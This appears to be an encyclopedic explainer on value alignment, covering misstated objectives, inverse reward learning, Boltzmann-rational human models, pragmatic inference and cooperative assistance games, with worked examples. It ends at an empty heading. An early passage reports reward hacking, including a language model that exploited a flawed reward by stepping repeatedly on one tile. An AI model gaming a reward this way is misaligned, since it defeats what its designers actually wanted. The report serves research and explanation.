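# Value alignment when machines learn from human communication

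## From a fixed reward to learning from what people say and do

Value alignment is the task of making a machine's objective match what the people it serves want. The objective is usually a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or action, with higher scores for better ones. A designer can write this rule by hand and have the machine maximise it, or the machine can start out uncertain about the rule and infer it from what people show, say, choose and correct. The second approach draws on robotics, reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward) and the study of human communication. The designer does not have to state the full objective beforehand, but the approach requires a model of how people express what they want, and that model may be wrong.

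### The wrongly stated objective

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, gave an early account of what can go wrong with a hand-written rule. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He added that a machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points but sacrifice national survival if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. In Wiener's account, such failures arise when people communicate incompletely with a machine about their common purpose and the machine then acts too fast for anyone to step in. Under those conditions, he warned, people must make certain that the goal they give the machine is the one they truly want, and not "a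 colorful imitation of it".

The standard illustration since then is a vacuum cleaner. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider scoring a cleaning machine by the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. A footnote adds that a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. The robot is working properly and scores highly under the rule its designer wrote.

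The textbook offers a better rule, which gives the robot a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. This removes the incentive to dump dirt, but someone still has to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing dirt, and decide how much noise a clean square is worth. Even then, a robot that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same score as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, and the owner may well prefer one of them.

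Language models can behave similarly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid puzzles from reinforcement learning into text and had language models play them. In one puzzle, a boat race, the designer wants laps around a circuit and pays reward for stepping onto arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, repeatedly stepped onto and off a single arrow tile. It averaged 12.66 on the hidden measure of intended performance, against 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. This case is less clear than the vacuum robot, though, because the prompts did not tell the models what the task was. GPT-5-mini also collected less of the visible reward (9.43 against 24.07), so it had not found the best way to exploit the flawed reward rule. Perhaps more telling, when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly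 on the visible reward in these puzzles, the visible score rose but the hidden one did not improve.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats Wiener's warning and the vacuum robot as instances of one value alignment problem, and observes that people are prone to misstate their objectives, as King Midas did. It also compares the machine with an employee. An employer who sets the wrong incentives gets the wrong work partly because employees have desires of their own. According to the paper, a machine has none, and misalignment arises entirely because the designer knows something about the objective that the machine does not. This is arguably too optimistic about training, which may fail to instil even a correctly written objective. But it explains the turn to learning, because a machine that lacks information about the objective can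 get it from people. The paper therefore proposes an assistance game, in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows.

### What people can tell a machine

A case study with a robot arm in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows why one statement of the objective is seldom enough. The arm had to trade off efficient movement against its distances from a person and from a table. A hand-written reward function produced good movements in two training set-ups, but many other reward functions would have produced the same movements. In two new set-ups, these functions produced very different movements, and some steered the arm too close to the person. Treating the hand-written function as one piece of evidence and adding two more, an improved movement and a comparison between two movements, eliminated the bad candidates. Every remaining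 reward function gave the right movement in all four set-ups.

People can supply such evidence deliberately through several channels:

- **Demonstrations.** The person performs the task as well as possible, and the machine infers what the performance was for. Inferring a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).
- **Comparisons.** The person picks the better of two behaviours.
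- **Corrections.** The person starts from something the machine did imperfectly and improves it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) counts both a push that moves a robot into the correct position and an explicit statement of a better action.
- **Commands.** "Go round the rug" tells the machine what to do.
- **Descriptions.** "That rug stains easily" tells the machine what matters and leaves it to work out what to do.
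- **Answers to questions.** The machine picks the topic, and the person's reply settles something it was unsure about.

People sometimes give a machine evidence about what they want without meaning to. A person who switches off a robot in a panic reveals that what the robot was about to do had very low reward. Jeon and colleagues also give the example, from earlier work, of a pristine carpet beside a paved path. The carpet's condition suggests that the people who live there avoid walking on it, so the robot should too.

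### Belief and Bayes' rule

A machine that learns from any of these channels has to keep track of what it does not yet know about the reward function. Researchers write theta for the function's unknown parameters, such as how much a person minds footprints on a rug. The machine's belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of theta.

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each theta is then proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the person's behaviour would be if that theta were the true one. If there are two candidates that start out equally probable, and the observed behaviour is three times as likely under the first as under the second, their new probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.

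The rule takes the likelihoods as inputs. To calculate them, the machine needs a model of how a person who wants a certain thing tries to get it or asks for it.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues offer one model for nearly all the channels. Whatever the person does, the machine treats it as a choice from a set of options by someone who wants high reward and mostly, though not always, picks well. They call this reward-rational choice. To read a signal this way the machine needs the option set, meaning everything the person could have done instead. It needs a mapping from options to outcomes, because reward attaches to what the robot does and a sentence or a push has no reward of its own. And it needs a number, beta, for how reliably the person picks the better option. The probability of a choice c is then

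P(c | theta) = exp(beta × r(c)) / [sum of exp(beta × r(c′)) over every option c′]

where r(c) is the reward, under theta, of the outcome that c stands for, or the average reward if it stands for several. A person who chooses like this is Boltzmann-rational: better options are likelier, but mistakes occur. At beta = 0 the person picks at random. As beta grows the person comes to pick the best option every time, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must have at least as much reward as every other. A negative beta describes someone who tends to pick the worse options.

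The exponential form is partly justified by how little it assumes. If we assume only that a person falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, the distribution that adds no further information (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger average shortfall means a smaller beta. The justification is weak because it treats human error as noise that depends only on how much reward is at stake, when people's actual errors often follow a pattern.

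The option sets and mappings that Jeon and colleagues assign to some of the channels look like this:

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any path | That path |
| Comparison | Either of the two paths on show | That path |
| Correction | Any push on the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Command | Any instruction within the task | All paths consistent with the instruction, equally likely |
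| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Hand-written reward function | Any reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environments |

A comparison is the easiest case to work through. Suppose a robot can reach a door by crossing a rug or going round it, and it considers two candidate rewards equally likely. Under the first, the person is careful of the rug, and going round is worth 2 while crossing is worth 0. Under the second, the person is in a hurry, and going round is worth 0 while crossing is worth 1. The robot offers both paths and the person chooses to go round. With beta = 1, a careful person makes that choice with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88, and a hurried one with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or 0.27. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of "careful"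 from 0.50 to 0.77. This result depends heavily on beta: the same choice would raise the probability to 0.99 with beta = 5, but only to 0.54 with beta = 0.1.

If the person instead gives a demonstration by walking round the rug, nobody has presented any options, so the machine has to assume some. Suppose it assumes four paths, one round the rug and three across it, with the same values as before. A careful person would go round with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 3), or 0.71, and a hurried one with probability 1 / (1 + 3 × exp(1)), or 0.11. The machine's belief that the person is careful rises to 0.87. The same route is stronger evidence as a demonstration than as an answer, because the person passed over three crossings instead of one. Whether it should be is debatable, because if the three crossings differ only by a footstep, they are really one alternative that the formula counts three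 times.

Demonstrations do tend to carry more information per signal, and not only because of this kind of double counting. In the small rug world that Jeon and colleagues use as an example, comparing two paths that both end at the goal reveals something only about the rug. A demonstration also reveals something about the goal, since the person passed over paths that never reach it. When they let an algorithm choose between the two kinds of query, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of human choice and finds much the same pattern. With five signals of one type, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. With unlimited signals, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any path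 against any other. Emergency stops ruled out the fewest in both cases. Both papers' results come from simulated feedback generated to fit the model, so they don't show how informative feedback from real people is.

### Literal and pragmatic reading

Commands fit the same scheme, and they show more clearly than paths do that a person's choice of one option over others is evidence. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves has literally obeyed this instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. A literal listener accepts any meaning that makes the words true, while a pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said.

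The standard mathematical treatment in linguistics is the Rational Speech Act framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds it up in three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker. For example, suppose the listener initially thinks a cup of coffee is equally likely to be warm or hot, and the speaker can say "warm" or "hot". Hot coffee is at least warm, so "warm" is true in both cases, while "hot" is true only of hot coffee.

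1. The literal listener hears "warm", which rules nothing out, and gives each state 1/2. On hearing "hot", this listener is certain that the coffee is hot.
2. The speaker picks words in proportion to how much probability the literal listener would then put on the truth. For hot coffee, "warm" scores 1/2 and "hot" scores 1, so the speaker says "warm" 1/3 of the time and "hot" 2/3 of the time. For coffee that is merely warm, "hot" is false and scores 0, so the speaker always says "warm".
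3. The pragmatic listener hears "warm" and applies Bayes' rule. The word had probability 1 if the coffee is merely warm and 1/3 if it is hot. The belief in "warm, not hot" is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/3), which is 3/4.

The extra quarter comes entirely from the word the speaker did not use. But if the listener knows that three in four coffees at this café are hot, the prior and the inference cancel, and the belief ends up at 1/2. Scontras and colleagues note that, more generally, strong expectations about the world can outweigh what a choice of words implies.

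The speaker in step 2 is Boltzmann-rational, with beta equal to 1 and the value of a word equal to the logarithm of the literal listener's accuracy. With beta = 2, the speaker would say "warm" of hot coffee only 1/5 of the time, and the pragmatic listener's belief would rise to 5/6. The framework is a formal version of the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming they are truthful, informative and brief. Jeon and colleagues call their treatment of language equivalent to this framework. The two have the same structure, but Jeon and colleagues' speaker weighs the reward of what the robot will do, while the speaker in the coffee example weighs only whether the listener ends up with the right belief.

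A listener who reasons in this way needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) extends the idea from single utterances to learning as a whole. It describes communicative learning as an exchange of messages between a teacher and a student who each model the other's mind.

### When the model of the person is wrong

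The coffee calculation is correct only if the speaker chooses words the way the listener assumes. Some people call any drinkable coffee "warm" and never say "hot". The word carries no information when they use it, so the right belief is the literal listener's 1/2, but a pragmatic machine would still arrive at 3/4.

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches the eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

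The harm from a wrong option set varies widely. Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in small grid worlds with lava and a goal, and gave the robot a false idea of which paths the person could have demonstrated. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch they tried, so a wrong option set often did no harm. The worst cases came when each side's set contained paths that the other's lacked and only the robot's set contained the best path. The loss could then be ten times as large as in the neighbouring types of mismatch. In the extreme case, the robot took the person's choice for the worst one available and shifted its belief towards the opposite of the true reward. Ordinary errors can also do damage. In a further simulation, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people naturally might. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected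 a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this assumption gave it a badly wrong belief about the reward.

With a fixed reward function, a designer's mistake is in the rule itself, where someone can read it. When people communicate the reward instead, the objective depends on their signals and on the machine's model of how they produce them, so an error in that model leads to an error in the objective. More data may not help. Suppose a sofa blocks every way across the rug, so the person has to walk around the rug, but the machine still assumes the four paths from before are available. One walk raises its belief in "careful" to 0.87 and three walks raise it above 0.99, though none of them reveals anything about how the person feels about the rug. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with the wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer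 could have written by hand.

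## A game in which only the human knows the goal

In an assistance game, the machine is a second player alongside the human, rather than only an observer of human behaviour as in inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined this game and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

### The elements of the game

The players are a human and a robot, which can be any machine. The table lists what a modeller has to specify. The right-hand column shows these specifications for the paper's example, in which the human makes a couple of paperclips or staples and the robot then makes many more.

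| Element | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the world can be in; both players see the current one | The stock of paperclips and staples, and the round |
| Human actions | What the human can do | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Robot actions | What the robot can do | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| Transition rule | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
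| Theta | The reward parameters, which only the human sees and which stay the same throughout | A number from 0 to 1, higher if the human cares more about paperclips |
| Reward function | One score for both players, given the state, both actions and theta | theta × paperclips made + (1 − theta) × staples made |
| Starting distribution | The probability of each first state and theta, which both players know | Every theta equally likely |
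| Discount factor, gamma | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, so both rounds count fully |

Chance draws the first state and theta, and shows theta to the human alone. At every step both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. Each follows a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action from what the player has seen so far. The human's policy can use theta. The robot's policy can use only past states and actions. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

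E[ sum over t of gamma^t × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; theta) ]

where s_t is the state at step t, the two a's are the human's and the robot's actions, and the average E runs over the starting distribution and any chance events along the way. Nothing in this formula rewards teaching or learning. They pay off anyway, because a robot that knows more about theta earns more for both players.

### Serving a reward without adopting it

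A robot that watches people in the morning may correctly infer that they want coffee. If it then adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. In an assistance game, the robot would instead have the coffee ready while the person was washing. Its objective is always the human's reward, and only its information about that reward changes.

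Hadfield-Menell considers this a minor repair. The more important change is that the human can teach. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. A person who wanted help in future would stop to show both, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Showing and asking both delay today's coffee, so a model in which people pursue only the task in front of them can't explain either. In an earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues, the machine also helped with a hidden goal, but the model treated the person as part of the environment, which left out any incentive to teach.

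### Why a belief is all the robot needs to remember

When two cooperating players each have private information, the time that general methods need to compute the best pair of policies grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier to solve because the only private information is theta, which the human knows from the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the two-player game into a planning problem for a single imagined coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not theta. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of theta, such as "make two staples if theta is below a third, one of each if it is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise". The human applies the rule to the true theta and acts. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it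 can infer from the action which values of theta are still possible.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in the original game has a counterpart in this problem that earns the same total reward. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible thetas. In a POMDP, a belief about the hidden state captures everything about the past that matters for choosing actions, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about theta and, for the human, theta itself. The human therefore has to keep track of what the robot believes, but the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

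### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game shows why a good demonstration may differ from a good performance. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes its batch, and the game ends.

Suppose the human acts as an expert, meaning they earn as much as possible on the first move. Two staples are worth 2(1 − theta), two paperclips are worth 2 × theta, and one of each is always worth 1. The expert therefore makes two staples if theta is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5.

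A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that theta is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Because the reward is linear in theta, the robot can plan as if theta were its average, 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 and fifty of each item are worth 50, so it makes ninety staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that theta is 0.5. Ninety of either item would then be worth 45, so it makes fifty of each.

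Suppose the true theta is 0.49, which means the human slightly prefers staples. The expert makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot follows with ninety staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, and the total is 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the first move earns 1.00, but the robot then makes fifty of each, worth 50, and the total is 51. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second.

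The human should do this whenever the total from one of each is higher. Two staples followed by ninety staples earn 92(1 − theta), while one of each followed by fifty of each earns 51. The two are equal when

92(1 − theta) = 51, so theta = 41/92, or about 0.446.

For a human who prefers paperclips, the corresponding equation is 92 × theta = 51, which gives theta = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these bounds the human does best by making one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at 0.5. The robot has no reason to change its replies when it learns of this new policy. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers an average theta of about 0.22, and ninety staples is still its best reply. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers an average of 0.5, and fifty of each is still best. Each player's policy is therefore the best reply to the other's.

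This example proves that acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, because doing so is in the users' interest. The gain here is small because the robot's ignorance of theta does little harm in this game. Averaged over all values of theta, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27, and a robot that knew theta from the start would raise it only to about 69.28.

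### Teaching a robot to navigate

For a larger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid. The reward at each point depended on how close that point was to a few fixed centres, called features, and theta gave each feature a positive or negative weight. In the first half of the game, the human steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and steered itself, using a reward function it had inferred with a standard IRL algorithm.

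The simulated expert went straight to the point of highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that point was and little else. The instructive human chose the path tau that maximised

phi(tau) · theta − eta × ||phi_theta − phi(tau)||²

Here phi(tau) measures how much of each feature the path collects, so the first term is the reward from the path. The vector phi_theta is the mix of features that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true theta. The second term penalises paths whose mix differs from phi_theta, and eta sets how much reward the human will give up for a clearer lesson. In the paper's example, the map has two areas of high reward, and the instructive path visits both.

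The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn thetas, with 3 features and with 10. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. Two other measures compared the inferred and true reward functions more directly. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each). The measures were only weakly correlated, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. On the two more direct measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, perhaps because there was less to teach.

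It is unsurprising that the instructive human did better, because this simulated human knew which algorithm the robot was running and planned the lesson around it. The experiment measures how much a well-informed teacher could add, but doesn't show whether people teach this way.

A follow-up varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be, using a parameter that works like beta. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human, even though the instructive human in this simulation made no random mistakes. If the robot thinks the human acts at random, it learns nothing from the demonstration. If it thinks the human is perfect, many different thetas predict the same best path, and the human cannot show the robot which one is right. When the robot expected some noise, it could learn about theta from the human's detours.

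### One human with one fixed goal

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is meant to be the simplest case of an assistance game, and that the real game has many people, changing rewards and much missing information. He described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. He thought at the time that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI, because machines could not yet track uncertainty about objectives well enough.

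Restricting the game to one human makes it fully cooperative. With several people, the robot has to serve some combination of their rewards, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a person may then gain by exaggerating their preferences. The game also assumes that theta never changes and that the human knows it. Someone who is still finding out which of two holidays they would enjoy does not yet know the theta they would need to teach the robot.

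Both players must also know the starting distribution, because the right lesson depends on what the robot already believes. Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game starts out sure that theta lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the human makes two staples, the robot's average estimate of theta becomes 0.45. At that average, ninety staples would be worth 49.5 and fifty of each item would be worth 50, so the robot makes fifty of each. At theta = 0.49, the human should therefore act as an expert, which gives a total of 51.02. The human can work this out only if they know the robot's initial belief, which an ordinary user of a real assistant is unlikely to know.

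### The cost of planning

Turning the game into a POMDP makes it easier to solve, but it is still hard. The coordinator must choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible theta, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of thetas. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a kitchen game in which a human and a robot each add one ingredient or nothing at every step, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three possible actions. With six recipes, there are 3^6, or 729, possible rules for the human, and combining these with the robot's three actions gives the coordinator 2,187 choices at every step.

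Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Any plan for the robot specifies how it would reply to each human action. Because the human knows theta, a planner can use those replies to calculate what the human would do for each theta and ignore every other rule. It then has to search only the robot's three actions, and the solution is still optimal. With three recipes, the time to solve the game exactly fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.31 seconds even for six. An approximate version could handle a game with about ten billion states.

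The same method does not require the human to play perfectly. The planner needs only a probability for each human action, based on how valuable that action is given the robot's plan. A Boltzmann-rational model of the human provides these probabilities, but the designer still has to choose the model and its beta.

Even so, Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe exact planning as too slow to do while a person waits. They identify a class of games in which it is fast. In these games, the human has actions for every goal that indicate only that goal and lose no reward, so one move reveals what the human wants. Their example is a block-building task with two possible target shapes. The office-supplies game is not in this class, because three human actions cannot identify every theta between 0 and 1, and making one of each at theta = 0.49 loses some reward.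 Approximate methods such as AssistanceZero can play much larger games, but without a proof that they play them well.

### Agreeing on what actions mean

Even with faster computers, the coordinator would still have to instruct both players, which amounts to programming the human as well as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they suggest that the solutions might help to train people as teachers.

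The same action can mean different things under different conventions. Suppose the two players have adopted a backward code in which making two paperclips means "I want staples". A human with theta = 0.1 makes two paperclips, worth 0.2, and the robot makes ninety staples, worth 81. The total of 81.2 is a little below the 82.8 they would earn by behaving straightforwardly, and neither player can do better by dropping the code while the other keeps using it. If the robot does not know the code, it makes ninety paperclips and the total is 9.2.

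Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion for a robot that chooses among several options on behalf of a person who is still learning which one gives the most reward. The pair can learn as fast as is theoretically possible if the person uses actions purely as signals, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes those signals differently from how the person encodes them.

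Even a milder mismatch between how the human acts and what the solution requires makes failure more common. In the kitchen game with four recipes, Malik and colleagues' simulated pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human signalled as the solution required. They succeeded about 70% of the time when the human cooked as if alone, and about 40% when the human also made mistakes.

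One response is to stop looking for the best pair of policies. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) reports that Shah and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that people will play their half of an optimal pair. They would have the robot find its best policy given a model of how people respond to it. This removes the need for an agreement, but the result is only as good as the model. Lazarski and Fisac instead look for a convention that both sides could reach separately. They treat what a person working alone would do as a focal point, an obvious choice people make without talking, like noon as a time to meet. The robot interprets each of the person's actions as a deliberate signal relative to that baseline. This would probably rule out the backward code, but the person still has to reason from the same baseline.

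### Learning to coordinate by playing

The two players might also arrive at a convention through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms proven to do this, in a somewhat different game made up of many short rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference theta and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many preferences and actions. The preference may change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The assistant never sees theta but does see the reward.

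The benchmark is the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. The algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of this total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human spell out a new policy for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

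The 63% guarantee comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu, on which each human action orders one response. The human orders whatever best suits the current preference, so the hard part is choosing the menu. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has many good ones, and efficient algorithms can guarantee 63% of the best possible value for problems with such diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in their game, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that are widely thought to have none.

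To coordinate, the human's algorithm repeatedly works out a good plan for both players from the preferences seen so far and carries out the human's half. The assistant runs a standard trial-and-error algorithm, with a separate copy for each human action, and adjusts to the current plan. The human's algorithm changes the plan only rarely because most of the assistant's losses come just after a change.

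This answers the computational objection for games of this kind, because the running time grows only polynomially with the number of preferences, actions and rounds. It answers the coordination objection only in part. The assistant no longer needs to know the human's policy in advance, or anything about the game beyond its own actions and the rewards it receives. But the human has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm that involves optimising over the assistant's possible policies, which nobody will do to choose between paperclips and staples. Letting the assistant see its rewards is also a large concession, because the robot in the original game has to act without seeing them, and in practice someone would have to score every round accurately.

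The guarantee also fails if preferences can depend on what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a game with three preferences and two human signals in which an adversary picks each preference after seeing the play so far. Any pair of learning algorithms then falls short of the best fixed policies by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The researchers leave open the case closest to the original game, a long interaction in which the preference stays the same.

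## Whether people act to reach a goal or to teach it

An assistance game gives people a reason to teach, but that does not mean they do, or that a machine should count on it. Someone who walks round a lawn may only be trying to get to the other side, or may take the same route partly to show a watching machine that the lawn is out of bounds.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses this case to distinguish two kinds of people and two kinds of machines. The pavement is already known to be allowed, and the machine has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, both routes suit the person equally well. The machine starts by treating "allowed" and "forbidden" as equally likely, then observes the person keeping to the pavement.

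A literal human acts only to reach the goal, taking each route half the time if the grass is allowed and always taking the pavement if it is forbidden. A literal machine assumes a literal human, so after seeing the person take the pavement, its belief in "forbidden" becomes 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A pedagogic human also acts to show the machine what the goal is. If the grass is allowed, this person always walks on it, because doing so shows that it is allowed. A pragmatic machine assumes a pedagogic human, so after seeing the person take the pavement, its belief in "forbidden" becomes 1. As with the word "warm" for coffee, the extra confidence comes from the person not choosing the alternative.

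Each machine errs when it assumes the wrong kind of human. If the human is pedagogic, the literal machine still gives a probability of one third to the grass being allowed, which the evidence no longer supports. If the human is literal and the grass is allowed, the pragmatic machine becomes certain half the time that it is forbidden. Later evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, and the probability of "allowed" is now zero.

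### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

The pragmatic machine reasons about a person who reasons about a literal machine. A cleverer person could anticipate the pragmatic machine, a cleverer machine could anticipate that person, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. The previous section avoided this regress by imagining a coordinator, which requires assuming that both players are perfectly rational and settle their policies beforehand. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) sought a solution for people who make mistakes and have no prior agreement with the machine. They adapted a model from the psychology of teaching, in which a teacher tends to choose examples that lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner takes this into account.

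Two equations define the solution. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; theta) be the total reward the pair can expect if the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R in state s, when the robot's belief is b and the true reward parameters are theta. The human's choice follows

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; theta) ∝ exp(beta × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; theta))

and the robot's new belief b′ is

b′(theta) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; theta) × b(theta)

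where ∝ means "proportional to". The robot's action appears in the human's choice because Fisac and colleagues assume that people can see what a robot is starting to do before they act.

The first equation is the usual Boltzmann-rational model of a human, except that Q includes the reward from whatever the robot does next, which depends on its new belief b′. The second equation is Bayes' rule. The human's choice and the robot's interpretation of it therefore depend on each other. A fixed point is a pair of rules, one for acting and one for interpreting, that are consistent with each other.

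The grass example shows how the two rules can settle. Suppose the person never steps on forbidden grass, and otherwise values a route by the probability it leads the machine to give the truth. With beta at 5, a literal machine that sees the person take the pavement gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.67. If the grass is allowed, the machine therefore gives the truth a probability of only 1/3 when the person takes the pavement, but 1 when they take the grass, so a person who anticipates this machine takes the grass with probability 0.97. A machine that expects such a person raises its probability for "forbidden" to 0.97 when it sees them take the pavement. That makes the pavement an even worse choice when the grass is allowed, and after two more rounds the probability settles at 0.993. With beta at 1, it settles at only 0.76, because someone who errs often may well take the pavement even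 when trying to show that the grass is allowed.

In a game with many steps, Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end and find a fixed point of this kind at every step. The robot takes the action with the highest expected Q given its belief. The human has to know that belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour. The model includes any misjudgement in the random error that beta describes.

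There may be more than one fixed point, as with paperclips and staples, where the backward code was also stable. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours and swapping them are both solutions, and the equations do not determine which one a person will use.

### Cooking an unknown recipe

Fisac and colleagues tested the solution in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where the robot does not know which meal the human wants. Either can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In a version with two recipes, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. Only the salad contains spinach. On the second turn the human waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the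 same wait but fails to work out the goal and does not complete the soup. The human acts identically in both cases, so the difference here comes entirely from how the robot interprets the wait.

With four recipes and a robot that begins with no idea which one the human wants, the pairs succeeded this often:

| Simulated pair | beta = 1 | beta = 2.5 | beta = 5 | Human never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
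| Literal human, literal robot (standard IRL) | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The advantage is very large at beta = 5 and small at beta = 1, where the human's actions are too erratic to convey much. In every column the robot's model of the human is exactly right, including the value of beta. The human and the robot both change between the rows, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's expecting it.

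In Malik and colleagues' kitchen game, when a simulated human signalled without error, the pair made the right meal every time with either a pragmatic robot or a literal robot that expected an error-free human. With a literal robot that expected mistakes, they succeeded 75% of the time. When the human cooked as if alone, success rates fell with all three robots, to between 67% and 74%. Most of the improvement in this game came from the human's teaching, and a literal robot could often benefit from it.

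### How people behave when someone is learning from them

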